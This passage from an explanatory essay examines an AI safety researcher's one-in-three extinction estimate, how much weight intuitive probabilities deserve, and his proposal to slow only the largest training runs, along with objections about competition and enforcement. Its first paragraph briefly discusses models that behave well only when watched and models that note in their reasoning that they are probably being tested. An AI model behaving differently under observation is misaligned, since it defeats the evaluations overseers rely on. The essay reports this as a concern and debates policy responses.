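Turner's point about monitoring comes closest to a change of mind. A model that behaves well only when watched resembles the schemer that, in 2024, he thought people had no good reason to expect. But he was objecting then to people predicting schemers from a counting argument, without evidence from real systems. Since then, developers have seen models remark in their written reasoning that a situation is probably a test. Turner could take such results seriously and still think the counting argument was wrong. Neither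 Spencer nor EconoTimes reports whether a particular experiment persuaded him.

Turner was already worried about AI acting on its own before the autumn, as his July warning about sealed military networks shows. So what changed seems to be mostly his emphasis, and the timing may partly explain it. In early September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead. Sam Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing its development, perhaps together with other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Turner's Guardian essay appeared three days after that report, when far more people than usual wanted to read about extinction. His estimate may also have risen during the year, but the two figures from September and October aren't enough to establish that.

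### What an intuitive probability can support

EconoTimes reports that Turner told NDTV Profit the one-in-three figure was an intuitive judgment based on his experience in AI safety, not derived from a formal model.

Eli Goldfine, a 14-year-old forecaster, argued on *Doom Debates* that nobody can estimate the probability of doom. Shapira answered that "you can't opt out" of reasoning with probabilities. He has a point, because a government that allows a huge training run is acting as though the danger were small enough to accept, whether or not anyone writes down a number. But having to use some number doesn't make a particular number informative. If a weather forecaster gives a one-in-three chance of rain on 300 different days, we can check whether it rained on about 100 of them, but there is no similar way to check Turner's forecast.

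The figure does show that a well-informed person is seriously worried. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that even this deserves little weight, since most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and working in the industry makes them less reliable. This is a reasonable warning about executives, who may gain from making their product sound powerful, but it applies less well to Turner, who gave up his salary and had attacked bad arguments for catastrophe when many of his colleagues accepted them. A different bias could still affect him. People usually go into AI safety because they already think the danger is real, so safety researchers will give higher numbers than equally clever chemists.

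The case for precautions doesn't depend much on whether the risk of extinction is 33% or 10%. Suppose slowing down would cut that risk by a tenth. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that would save about 275 million lives on average if Turner's 33% is right, and about 8 million if the true risk is only 1%. Someone who thinks his estimate is 30 times too high could therefore support the same policy, unless they expected the delay to cause millions of deaths, for example by holding back new medicines.

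The weak point in this calculation is the tenth, which I made up. A slowdown might achieve nothing if researchers don't know how to use the extra time, and it might do harm if a less careful developer took the lead. Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute where Yudkowsky works, puts the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of percent, but he told Shapira that the people trying to pause AI are "bad people". We can't work out what a slowdown would do from a probability of doom, so we need a separate argument for that.

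### Slowing the largest training runs

Turner proposed that leading companies slow only their largest training runs, to give researchers more time to work on safety. A training run produces a model by having thousands of chips adjust its internal numbers, often for months. Smaller laboratories and ordinary businesses could continue their work. EconoTimes reports that he gave an Indian startup's farming assistant as an example of what could continue.

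Turner targeted large training runs because, he said, researchers may struggle to predict what will emerge from them or to keep the resulting systems aligned with what people want. A farming assistant built on an existing model is much less likely to behave in unexpected and dangerous ways. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide, so a limit on them would also be easier to check than one on all AI development.

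The main objection is competition. Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, quotes the view that business pressure makes it impossible to stop models from improving, and that "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead." Spencer reports that President Trump has said much the same about the advantage of winning the race. Khoja thinks the two countries could solve this by putting auditors inside each other's AI laboratories, much as they might inspect nuclear weapons. But an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says an agreement could be even harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

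Even a successful limit might not address part of what Turner fears. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do the work of AI researchers and might find ways to get much more out of the same number of chips. Models could then become far more capable without larger runs. A limit would have to tighten as methods improved, or also cover the use of AI for AI research. A company could also split a big run into smaller ones unless the rule counted them together. The reports of Turner's speech don't mention a size threshold or who would enforce it.

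Turner's remarks about Google make enforcement especially important. At the summit he compared the part of the AI industry that calls these risks fake to the tobacco and oil companies that lied about cancer and climate change. The comparison doesn't fit the whole industry, since Amodei and Hubinger openly discuss the danger, and Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. But admitting the danger doesn't commit a company to slowing down when a competitor is about to overtake it.

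In the newsletter version of *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner wrote that "pledges of conscience often vaporize on contact with power." A voluntary slowdown would be such a pledge, so by his own argument it would need a binding contract or a law behind it.
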